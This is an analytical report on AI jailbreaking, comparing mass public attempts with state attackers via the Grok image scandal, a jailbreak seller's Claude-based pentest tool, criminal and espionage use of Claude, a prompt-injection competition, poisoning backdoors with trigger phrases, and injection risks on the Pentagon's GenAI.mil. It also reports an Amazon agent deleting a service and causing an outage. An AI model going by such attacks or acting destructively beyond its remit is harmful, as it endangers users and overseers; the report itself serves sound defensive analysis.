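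Contests make some parts of an attack easier than they would be in reality. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants were told automatically whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company didn't patch the classifiers during the week. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. That takes knowledge of chemistry or biology, which none of these tests measured. A government can hire people who have both that knowledge and skill at jailbreaking.

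AI is making attack skill easier to obtain. A language model runs the adaptive attack that brought Gemini 3 down to 20, and every more capable open-weight model gives its users a more capable attacker. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Somebody still had to invent it, but software can repeat the work for people who couldn't have invented it, including criminals without a state's staff. Skilled attackers and numerous attackers will be harder to tell apart if many people can rent the same skill.

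None of the tests included a hostile state's team. The institute's staff are probably the nearest equivalent. They are government specialists who work on jailbreaks full time, and they have never failed to break a system. But the developers cooperate with them, and they report what they find so the companies can fix it. A foreign intelligence service would have to avoid bans and detection, which should slow it down, but it would also have the time and secrecy discussed earlier and could steal a description of the defences. The published hours and prices don't account for these difficulties or advantages.

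## Have crude attempts or skilled ones caused more real failures?

One of the largest known failures of a public chatbot required no skill. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes requests to remove clothes, add a bikini or make the pose sexual. Grok posted the results publicly.

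The newspaper counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 images from the eleven days that began on 29 December. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65%, which implies about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. The Center's total includes men and children, whereas the newspaper counted only women. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the Center's figure for women alone at almost two million, which is close to the newspaper's estimate.

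The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. This figure is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction, and age is hard to judge from a picture. Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center didn't assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some users edited pictures of themselves, so not every image had a victim.

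X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. But the separate Grok app continued to generate undressed images of real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Both estimates cover only the period before the restrictions took effect, so they don't measure how well the restrictions worked.

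### A jailbreak or a missing safeguard?

A jailbreak gets around a safeguard, and most of Grok's users don't seem to have encountered one. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* gives "put her in a bikini" as an example of what they typed. Musk joined in at first by reposting bikini pictures of himself and Bill Gates. X had offered users the editing feature on 29 December, so someone who used it to put a stranger in a bikini was abusing that person but, as far as we know, wasn't getting around a safeguard.

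The images of children are a harder case, because any developer's safeguards should prevent them. But if a plain request was enough to get such an image, the episode is best described as a missing safeguard, since the user didn't show any ability to break one.

The crowd made this failure so large only because each attempt apparently had a high chance of success, which limits what the case can show about volume and skill. Nobody outside xAI can calculate that chance, because the estimates count finished images and leave out refusals. If a filter had stopped 95% of the requests that produced the 3 million sexualised images, users would still have obtained about 150,000 images, plus any they got by rewording blocked requests.

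### What different attackers can afford

Grok's users wanted a picture or a laugh, and until 9 January it cost them nothing. Attackers who want money have to be more careful about costs. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research analysed their problem in 2010, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. He asked why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic precautions.

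Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted ones, which take some effort for each person. Mass email is the standard example of a scalable attack. Once an attacker has the equipment, sending ten million fraudulent emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's account of Herley's talk.

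A simplified version of the model fits in one line. Suppose an attacker approaches N people, succeeds with a share y of them, and gains V from each success. If the attack costs F to set up and c for each person approached, then

profit = N(yV − c) − F

For a scalable attack, c, the cost of each additional target, is close to zero. Suppose a fraud costs $10,000 to set up and reaches ten million people, and one in 100,000 of them loses $200. The attacker takes $20,000 from 100 victims and makes a $10,000 profit, despite failing 99.999% of the time. If the method cost even one cent more per person, the extra $100,000 would turn that profit into a $90,000 loss. Mass attackers therefore need cheap methods that work on many different people without adjustment.

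A targeted attacker makes money only if the gain from each success (V) is greater than the cost per person attacked (c) divided by the success rate (y). An attacker who spends $500 on each person and succeeds one time in ten has to gain more than $5,000 from each success. If the targets had only $200 to lose, the attacker would lose an average of $480 per attempt. Targeted attackers therefore need victims of much more than average value and a way to recognise those victims in advance. Herley points out that wealth and fame are concentrated enough to make this possible. By Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone.

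A state doesn't have to make a profit, so this limit doesn't apply to it in the same way. A diplomat's mailbox may be worth a great deal to a foreign ministry even if no criminal would buy access to it. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group described earlier, broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, partly to reach particular guests connected with Ukraine. A fraudster probably wouldn't take that much trouble over a few travellers. A state has limited staff and must choose whom to spy on, but it can continue with one target long after a criminal would have given up.

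Herley makes a similar distinction in a later paper, *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*. It describes the traditional advice to block every possible attack as appropriate in high-assurance settings but entirely inappropriate for financially motivated crime, where many technically possible attacks are unprofitable. A developer that faced only criminals could sensibly leave some expensive attacks unblocked, but cost won't reliably deter states.

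The division between criminals and states isn't perfect, because some state groups, especially North Korean ones, also steal for money. According to a summary of Verizon's 2025 figures by ASIS International, an association for security managers, 28% of incidents involving state-sponsored groups had a financial motive and 74% had an espionage motive, so some must have had both.

### Trim, and the falling price of reach

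People who develop jailbreaks and sell them fall between the crowd and the state. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, describes a Russian-speaking seller who uses the name Trim. Trim first posted a free tutorial on a Russian cybercrime forum, naming six methods for getting Claude Opus to write malicious software. On 21 June 2026, Trim returned with a product called AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for weaknesses. (A "pentest", or penetration test, is supposed to be a break-in attempt that the owner has approved.) Maor dates the tutorial to 13 March, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March. Either way, the product followed about three months later.

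Trim's product uses Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the most serious weaknesses and a Chinese model, GLM-5, to write reports on how to exploit them. Fourteen conventional scanning tools do much of the remaining work. Trim says the product can assess a website and produce a report in under ten minutes. Trim needed little money, since the tutorial told readers where to buy a black-market Claude key for $4.

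In Herley's terms, Trim turned a targeted attack into a scalable one. Somebody had to work out how to get past Claude's refusals, but once that method was built into a product, adding another customer or website took almost no extra work. The jailbreak forums of 2023 were also divided between people who discovered jailbreaks and people who copied them, but Trim's customers don't even have to paste a prompt.

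It is unclear whether the product did any harm. Maor's account relies on Trim's own posts, and sellers on criminal forums exaggerate. Maor names no victims or paying customers. Trim was offering free access to the first fifty testers and still looking for partners to help make money from the product. Another forum user confirmed the jailbreak methods, but the tutorial listed other models to try when Claude refused, so the methods evidently didn't always work.

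Maor, whose company sells security products, probably overstates how much attackers gain from leaked instructions. Trim said that the instructions given to Claude came from a leaked set written for Fable 5, and Maor calls the significance of such a leak "enormous" because attackers could study the exact rules they need to get around. That would help them, but Fable also has refusal training and separate filters, which attackers can't remove by reading the instructions. Instructions written for Fable also don't give Opus any of Fable's abilities.

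Google said in September 2026 that AI lets attackers work at a scale once typical of larger and better-resourced groups, such as those linked to states. SecurityWeek rephrased this as "nation-state-level reach" in its headline. The main example is the criminal group TeamPCP, which used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass password-theft campaign in less than six hours.

A group that can attack a thousand companies in an afternoon may still lack the skill or patience to get into the one ministry it cares about. But in Herley's model, cheaper attacks make more people worth targeting, because the lowest value of a victim worth attacking is c/y, the cost per person divided by the success rate. If AI cuts the targeted attacker's cost from $500 per person to $5, and the success rate stays at one in ten, the threshold falls from $5,000 to $50. Someone with $200 to lose would then be worth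 attacking.

Something like this already seems to be happening to companies. Anthropic describes criminals, probably affiliates of an extortion collective called ShinyHunters, who used Claude to navigate unfamiliar networks. In one case they went from a developer's stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

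### What ordinary data breaches suggest

No public register shows how often criminals and states succeed in misusing AI. The nearest thing is the record of ordinary data breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, 88% of them caused by outsiders. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), using Verizon's charts, attributes 87% of the breaches by outsiders to organised criminals and 15% to state-affiliated groups. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some breaches must appear under both. Criminals caused nearly six times as many known breaches as states.

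The true ratio may be lower. Verizon took much of its data from ransomware gangs' own posts about their victims. The gangs have reasons to boast, and Verizon suspects that a significant share of those entries are made up. Spies try to keep their breaches secret, so the count probably misses more of them.

Organised criminals aren't necessarily crude either, so the ratio doesn't directly compare crude attacks with skilled ones. Verizon's data on attack methods are more useful for that. The most common way in was exploiting a software flaw, which happened in 31% of breaches, and many of the flaws were old. Attackers used some of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws almost every day. About 80% of those had been in the public database since before 2024, so attackers don't have to discover new flaws if victims leave old ones unfixed.

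The comparison with chatbots is weakest on this point. Each company has to fix its own computers, and the median time to completely fix a flaw on the list was 43 days. The developer of a hosted chatbot can update it for all users at once, so an old jailbreak should stop working sooner than an old hacking tool does. Breach counts also don't measure how many attempts failed or how much damage each success did.

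For Verizon's report, Anthropic also supplied data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. It rated fewer than 1% of them, at most seven people or groups, as a high or critical risk. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted techniques Verizon looked at were used by at most one known piece of malware, while the typical technique was already used by 55. The risk rating reflects how sophisticated and active a user seemed, so it doesn't measure harm, but it is good evidence that nearly all the hackers Anthropic catches are using familiar techniques.

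AI help doesn't guarantee more successful attacks. Phishing, or tricking people with fraudulent messages, made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a system, but its share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon suspects that AI raises weak phishers' writing to a standard that most organisations can already cope with.

### Frequency, severity and skill

The table scores six cases from 1 to 3, based on rough judgements. For frequency, 1 means fewer than 100 known harmful images or compromised organisations, 2 means 100 to 100,000, and 3 means more. For severity, 2 means serious harm to one person or organisation, and 3 means harm to thousands of people at once or to a government's security. For skill, 1 means plain requests or copied tricks, 2 means competent work with known methods, and 3 means new tools or newly discovered flaws, including any the attacker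 developed with AI.

| Case | Frequency | Severity of one failure | Skill used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's users | 3: about 2 to 3 million images | 2 | 1 |
| Trim | No known victims | Unknown | 2 |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | 2: thousands of organisations, mostly customers of a few providers | 3: millions of payment card records from one victim | 2 |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | 1: at least four websites and a few other systems | 3: about 140,000 records that included political opinions | 3 |
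| GTG-1002 (China) | 1: a handful of intrusions | At least 2, since Anthropic names no victims | 2 |
| GTG-20006 (Russia) | 1: mail from at least eight organisations | 3: also more than 300,000 national identity records | 3 |

Crude attempts have caused far more failures than skilled ones. Even if only one in a hundred of the sexualised Grok images harmed somebody, that would be tens of thousands of harmful images, far more than all the intrusions in the other five cases. The most serious single failures came from skilled people, or from people who used a model that supplied the skill. The two cases that involved the most skill were the least frequent, but the criminals with intermediate skill did at least as much visible damage as either state group.

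Six cases can't establish a pattern. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and the Grok images came to light partly because Grok posted them in public. The six cases don't include jailbreaks that harm someone in private, such as a fraud script that worked. The scale is also too coarse for the Grok case, because an image of an abused child gets the same score as an image that puts an adult in a bikini without their consent.

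People can also reasonably disagree about how to compare the harms, because they have no common measure. Someone who cares about the number of victims will rank Grok as worse, while a defence ministry will worry more about GTG-20006, which stole from the makers of Ukraine's drones.

### Does "state" mean "sophisticated"?

States often use unskilled methods, although the comparison so far assumes that they are the skilled attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state groups posing as students and contestants, and GTG-1002, a suspected Chinese espionage campaign, told Claude that it worked for security firms. Trend Micro tracks a lone Russian-speaking fraudster, known as bandcampro, who told nearly the same lie. He began his attempt to get past a model's safeguards by claiming to be an authorised penetration tester. He impersonated an American veteran on Telegram and ran a channel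 for American conspiracy theorists, probably to steal cryptocurrency.

The reverse also happens. The hacktivist in the table used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and then carried it out.

This objection is right about prompts. If the table scored only the attackers' wording, GTG-1002 would get a 1, the same as Grok's users. Most of the state jailbreaks caught so far look like amateur ones, so anyone who expects them to look different will miss them.

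But states differ from the public in their planning, tools and time rather than in clever wording. GTG-1002's lie was simple, but the program around it took work to build, and the group knew which organisations it wanted to enter and what to steal from them. GTG-20006 had customised workflows for tasks ranging from phishing to rebuilding its malware. Most people who copy a jailbreak from a forum have no comparable plan for using the answer. States also have the freedom from the need to profit that Herley's model describes, so they can spend months on one target even if every prompt they send is ordinary.

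A successful simple lie also shows only how much skill that attack required. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most strongly guarded models, and all the hacking cases in its report involved other Claude models. Attackers may have avoided the stricter models because the others were good enough, or some may have got through without Anthropic noticing. Either way, the known incidents come mostly from models on which a simple lie could work, so they don't show how well a state would do against a model on which it doesn't.

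## Do attacks by millions of users make a model safer against states?

Public jailbreaking may also protect a model, because every attempt is a free test of its safeguards. When somebody gets past them, the developer can find the conversation in its logs, or the prompt on a forum, and fix the weakness so that state hackers can't use it either. Military users could benefit too, since some run versions of the same commercial models. Before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, the US government ran Claude on classified networks, and the military used it for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, according to ASIS International.

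The argument is strongest for a state group that uses a public chatbot as a customer, since the group faces the same safeguards that the crowd has been testing. It is weaker for an attack on a military system, because the crowd would have to find the weakness that the state wants to use, and the fix would have to reach the military's copy of the model.

### How testing makes failures rarer

Software engineers have a theory of how much this kind of testing helps. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, tried to explain why large programs improve so slowly. If a bug makes a share ε of random tests fail, the chance that it survives t tests unnoticed is about e^(−εt), which shrinks very fast. But records from IBM's mainframe operating systems had shown a much slower improvement for the system as a whole:

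E(t) ≈ k/t

Here E(t) is the chance that the next test fails after t tests, if engineers fix every bug they find, and k is a constant for the program.

The explanation is that bugs differ. Testing soon removes those that cause frequent failures, and leaves more and more of those that cause rare ones. Suppose that the density of bugs with failure rate ε is k/ε, so that rare-failure bugs are the most numerous. Adding up the failures from all the surviving bugs gives

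∫₀^∞ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

This is close to what happened with harmful requests of unequal difficulty, where many exponential curves added up to a power law.

If k is 10, the program fails about one test in 100 after 1,000 tests, and one in 100,000 after a million. Ten times as much testing makes failures ten times as rare, so a chatbot that has already been through 100 million tests needs another 100 million to halve its failure rate.

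The formula assumes that the tests resemble the way people will use the program. Testers usually concentrate on some parts of it, and Brady and colleagues show that bugs outside those parts remain. They also report from their own experience that when a team passes "tested" software to someone new, that person often finds important bugs quite quickly. Similarly, outside experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage classifier that contestants had missed.

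The theory only partly fits chatbots. Many jailbreak attempts are copies, so there are far fewer useful tests than attempts. Fixes can also be too narrow, as some of OpenAI's were in 2023. And developers replace their models often, so some of the testing has to start again.

The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed forty times as long to break a newer model as an older one, which is the best sign that safeguards are improving. Davies credits such gains to the companies' engineering work. Users' jailbreak attempts may have supplied some of the examples that the engineers used, but the attempts alone wouldn't have produced the improvement.

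Brady and colleagues also consider programs built from parts that have had different amounts of testing. This matters for military systems, which may connect a well-tested commercial model to new software, such as a search tool for intelligence files. Suppose k is 1 for both parts, the model has been through a million tests and the search tool through 1,000, and every request uses both. The model fails once in a million requests and the search tool once in 1,000, so the search tool causes 99.9% of the failures. Another million public attempts on the model would barely change the whole system's failure rate.

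### Would the crowd find what a state keeps secret?

Outsiders can't check whether jailbreakers find the same weaknesses that intelligence agencies hold, but two studies measured a similar overlap for ordinary software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, studied "zero-days", flaws with no publicly available fix. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for flaws that more than one party had reported to a software maker.

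| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as rediscovery | Outsiders find and disclose a flaw that a private group kept secret | A second party reports a flaw, usually before a fix is public |
| Data | 207 exploits (working attacks on flaws), 2002 to 2016 | 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 2009 to 2017 |
| Software | Mostly closed source, especially Microsoft's | Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
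| Rediscovered after three months | Less than 1% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Main estimate | 5.7% after a year | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |

Much of the gap probably comes from how the flaws got into each dataset. The second study includes only flaws that someone had found and reported. When one bounty hunter finds a flaw, others are likely to be looking with the same tools. Herr and colleagues also count a flaw as rediscovered when both Google's automated testing and an outsider find it. The private group in the RAND study was choosing flaws for attacks and kept them to itself.

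Severity may matter too. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one severity level below. The flaws that attackers value most may therefore be harder than average to find. The length of the observation period can't explain the gap, because Herr and colleagues mostly stop counting rediscoveries once a fix is public, which should make their estimate too low.

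Herr and colleagues reject the lower figure, partly because the RAND dataset is secret and only about 127 of its exploits had accurate dates. The first version of their own paper included duplicates from a single source, and correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. In that version they also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that calculation from the revision, so the estimate is no longer reliable.

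The gap between the two studies may also be smaller than the gap between their headline figures. Ablon and Bogart found that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years after its initial discovery. If the risk is the same every year, about 13% of exploits are lost each year, which is more than twice RAND's 5.7% and nearly the same as the other study's overall rate. The 5.7% describes a stockpile, which contains flaws of different ages, and some exploits may have stopped working for reasons other than rediscovery. A range of 6 to 13% a year seems a fairer reading of the RAND data than 5.7% alone.

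The RAND study is the more relevant of the two to a state's secrets. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that it measures how often secret flaws become public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry that a rival agency will find them. This limits the study's use in the debate about stockpiles but makes it more useful here, where the issue is whether the public finds what an agency has hidden. Over the 14 years of data, the public found 40% of the private group's flaws. On either study's main estimate, more than four-fifths of a stock of secret flaws would still be secret after a year.

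Rediscovery may have become more common since 2017. Several of the hackers described earlier used AI to find previously unknown flaws, and people who search with the same few models may well find the same ones. A developer that retrains its model may also destroy a state's secret jailbreak without ever learning that it existed, whereas a software flaw can survive for years in old code that nobody changes.

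Finding and fixing the easy flaws still has some value. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, doubted that it did much good in the long run. A later study of Chrome's open-source base and Firefox, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), found clear benefits, because fixes left attackers with flaws that were harder to find. The same should be true of chatbots. Most state groups caught so far relied on simple lies, and a developer that blocked those lies would force them to spend more effort.

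### Which attacks carry over to other models?

A state can copy the jailbreaks that users discover as easily as a developer can fix them. How much this helps the state depends on how well the jailbreaks transfer between models.

The largest public test of this used the agent-hijacking competition that CAISI helped to analyse. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, excluding duplicates, and that 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

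In most scenarios, the contestants' hidden instructions had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. This kind of attack is much closer to what a spy or saboteur might want than a request for malware is. But contestants could see the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly what action to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

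Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Under Brady and colleagues' formula, failures become rarer only if somebody fixes each one, and the competition measured attacks rather than repairs. Hundreds of thousands of attempts didn't make the models harder to break while the competition was running. Any benefit had to come afterwards, when the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

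To measure transfer, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44 to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they did well against other weak models. CAISI says attacks transferred from more robust models to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

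But attacks that had broken Sonnet 4.5 also worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time, and 44 attacks is a small sample. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models transfer to other models because they exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Another possible reason is that only the best contestants broke Opus 4.5, and their attacks were better. The competition's most widely reusable attack, a template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, came from one person.

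Some users' attacks are much more useful as tests than others. The developer of a strong chatbot will learn very little from millions of attempts on a weak one. A few successful attacks on the strongest model can help every developer who hears about them, but they can also help a state attack a military system built on an older or weaker model.

CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview from September 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan and a senior author of the competition study, discussed jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Some attacks of this kind use a small model's weights to calculate text that will jailbreak it, which is very different from a contestant guessing what might work.

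In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that attacks calculated from a model's weights still work but transfer to other models less reliably than they used to, because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. Fredrikson may have been describing earlier successes, in which case the two accounts are compatible.

Even if attacks rarely transfer between models, transfer would be useful to a state. The state can practise on a small model on its own computers, where no developer sees the failures, and try only the best attacks on the real target. The target's developer gets none of the testing that a crowd would have provided.

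### Failures that nobody in the crowd is looking for

Jailbreakers mostly want forbidden content, and they can tell when they get it. A state that attacks an opponent's assistant may want a summary that omits one report, or a leak that leaves no sign in the answer. A chatbot could remain vulnerable to such attacks for years while millions of people tried to make it write malware or erotica. In Brady and colleagues' terms, this vulnerability is outside the area the testers are concentrating on.

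Backdoors are the extreme case because attackers design them to stay hidden. Souly, Rando and colleagues studied how much training data an attacker has to poison in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

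A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked for every size of model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, a larger training set gives little protection and offers more places to hide them.

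Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger that acts as a jailbreak. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger words came after them. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar phrase.

Random prompting has almost no chance of finding such a trigger. If the trigger consists of five words picked at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible phrases. If ChatGPT receives 3.7 billion messages a day, and each contains 100 random five-word sequences, someone would hit the trigger about once every 740,000 years. Real messages aren't random, but an attacker can choose a phrase that nobody would naturally write. Jailbreakers usually improve a prompt by noticing which versions nearly work, but here a phrase close to the trigger gets the same refusal as any other.

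These experiments don't prove that a state could do the same to a leading model. Even the largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Ordinary retraining may therefore protect against some backdoors better than jailbreaking attempts by any number of users.

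Attackers could also poison custom military models. ASIS International reports that the US government has used Anthropic's models to create custom versions for national security customers. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get data for this later training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they say researchers know less about how practical this would be. If someone poisoned that data, the backdoor would exist only in the custom version, so public attacks on the ordinary model could not expose it.

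### Do the fixes reach military users?

Developers can fix a jailbreak only after they learn of it. They can search their own logs, but they may not recognise a new technique, and people who want to report one often have nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

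Another problem is that both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have confidentiality agreements that bar participants from publishing their findings without permission, even after a fix. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open and explicitly allows such warnings, but it doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to pass reports to every affected developer, which would make the crowd's testing considerably more useful.

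Fixes are even less certain to reach military users. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no visibility into them and no technical means to control them or shut them down, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a legal interest in stressing how little control it has, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. But if its description is accurate, Anthropic can't learn from an attack on a deployed military copy unless the military tells it. It presumably can't repair that copy remotely either, so the military would have to install a new version.

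The Pentagon argued in a court filing, reported by The News, that giving Anthropic continued access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would create an unacceptable risk. Yet a developer needs some form of access, or at least a regular exchange of data, to notice attacks and send fixes quickly. The military therefore gains less from the public's testing as it shuts its supplier out more completely.

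No public source establishes how soon fixes reach military versions, or whether developers receive records of attempted attacks on them. This applies to both classified systems and office assistants such as those on GenAI.mil. If, for example, a developer fixes a published jailbreak in ten days but a military copy goes without the fix for six months, a foreign agency has more than five months to hide the same technique in a document that the military's assistant will read.

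## Which deployment faces the most adversarial pressure, civilian or military?

The best documented military deployment of language models is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for office work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that staff need a common access card, the military's identity card, and must be on the department's unclassified network to use it. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Most of the work is routine, such as drafting job descriptions and reports to Congress.

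### How busy is GenAI.mil?

Officials have made the platform sound busier than it is. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this as 1.5 million daily users. But a month earlier, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave totals of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since the launch. That is about 44 prompts per user in five months, or two a week. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, the total would have reached 57 million in 38 days.

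Michael probably counted everyone who had ever logged in. CDAO, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, says only that 1.6 million people "have used" the platform in its first six months. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports that in September another official, James Mazol, said 1.7 million had used it and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that even the June figure was only 43% of the workforce.

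Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total of everyone who had ever used the platform. Both figures can be right if Mazol's was old. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had already reported 1.7 million users on 1 September, the day after ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The new models may have attracted many more.

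The figure of 57 million prompts may also be out of date. CDO Magazine's report gives 870,000 sessions with AI agents, but *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) cites an official who said staff had already passed 1.1 million by mid-April, at about 180,000 a week. GenAI.mil was receiving nearly 500,000 prompts a day if the totals date from early April, or about 350,000 if they date from late May. ChatGPT receives roughly 3.7 billion messages a day, about ten thousand times as many.

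ChatGPT's users seem to make about one jailbreak attempt for every 500 messages. At that rate, military staff would have made 700 to 1,000 attempts a day in the spring of 2026. The true number is probably lower, because the identity card ties each prompt to a named employee. Michael compared the rules for GenAI.mil with those for web browsers at work, which staff could also use to look up forbidden things, though policies prohibit it.

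Traffic has grown since then. If half a million heavy users now each send ten prompts a day, and one prompt in 500 is a jailbreak attempt, they make 10,000 attempts a day. That is still at most 1/500 of the central estimate for ChatGPT.

### What can still get in

The identity card keeps strangers from typing into GenAI.mil, but about three million people, including contractors, are entitled to use it. A foreign agency needs to recruit only one of them. Every prompt that person typed could leave a record, so planting a document for colleagues' assistants to read might be safer.

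Outsiders can plant documents too. By the spring of 2026, staff had uploaded more than 6.9 million documents, and the platform can also search the web and do longer research on it. Some of those files must have come from suppliers, job applicants and others outside the department. If one document in 100,000 contained a hidden instruction, staff would have uploaded 69 of them. In the public agent-hijacking competition, 8.5% of such attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at that rate about six of the 69 would have worked. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and the contestants knew more about their targets than a real attacker would, but the example shows why prompt counts are a poor measure of adversarial pressure here.

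Staff also built more than 103,000 agents on the platform in under five weeks, using Google's Agent Designer, which requires no programming. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can draw on various data sources, and staff can share the agents they make with their teams. (The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since 2025.) The agents had run 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, an average of about eleven each, but a popular one may run thousands of times a week for different people. An attacker who corrupted a popular agent, or a source it reads, would reach all of those people at once.

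An agent can also do more damage than a chatbot if someone fools it. Breaking Defense describes Kiro, an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a software service to start again, causing a 13-hour outage with no attacker involved. The harm a hijacked military agent could do depends on what its maker has allowed it to change. Many popular military agents only draft documents for a person to review.

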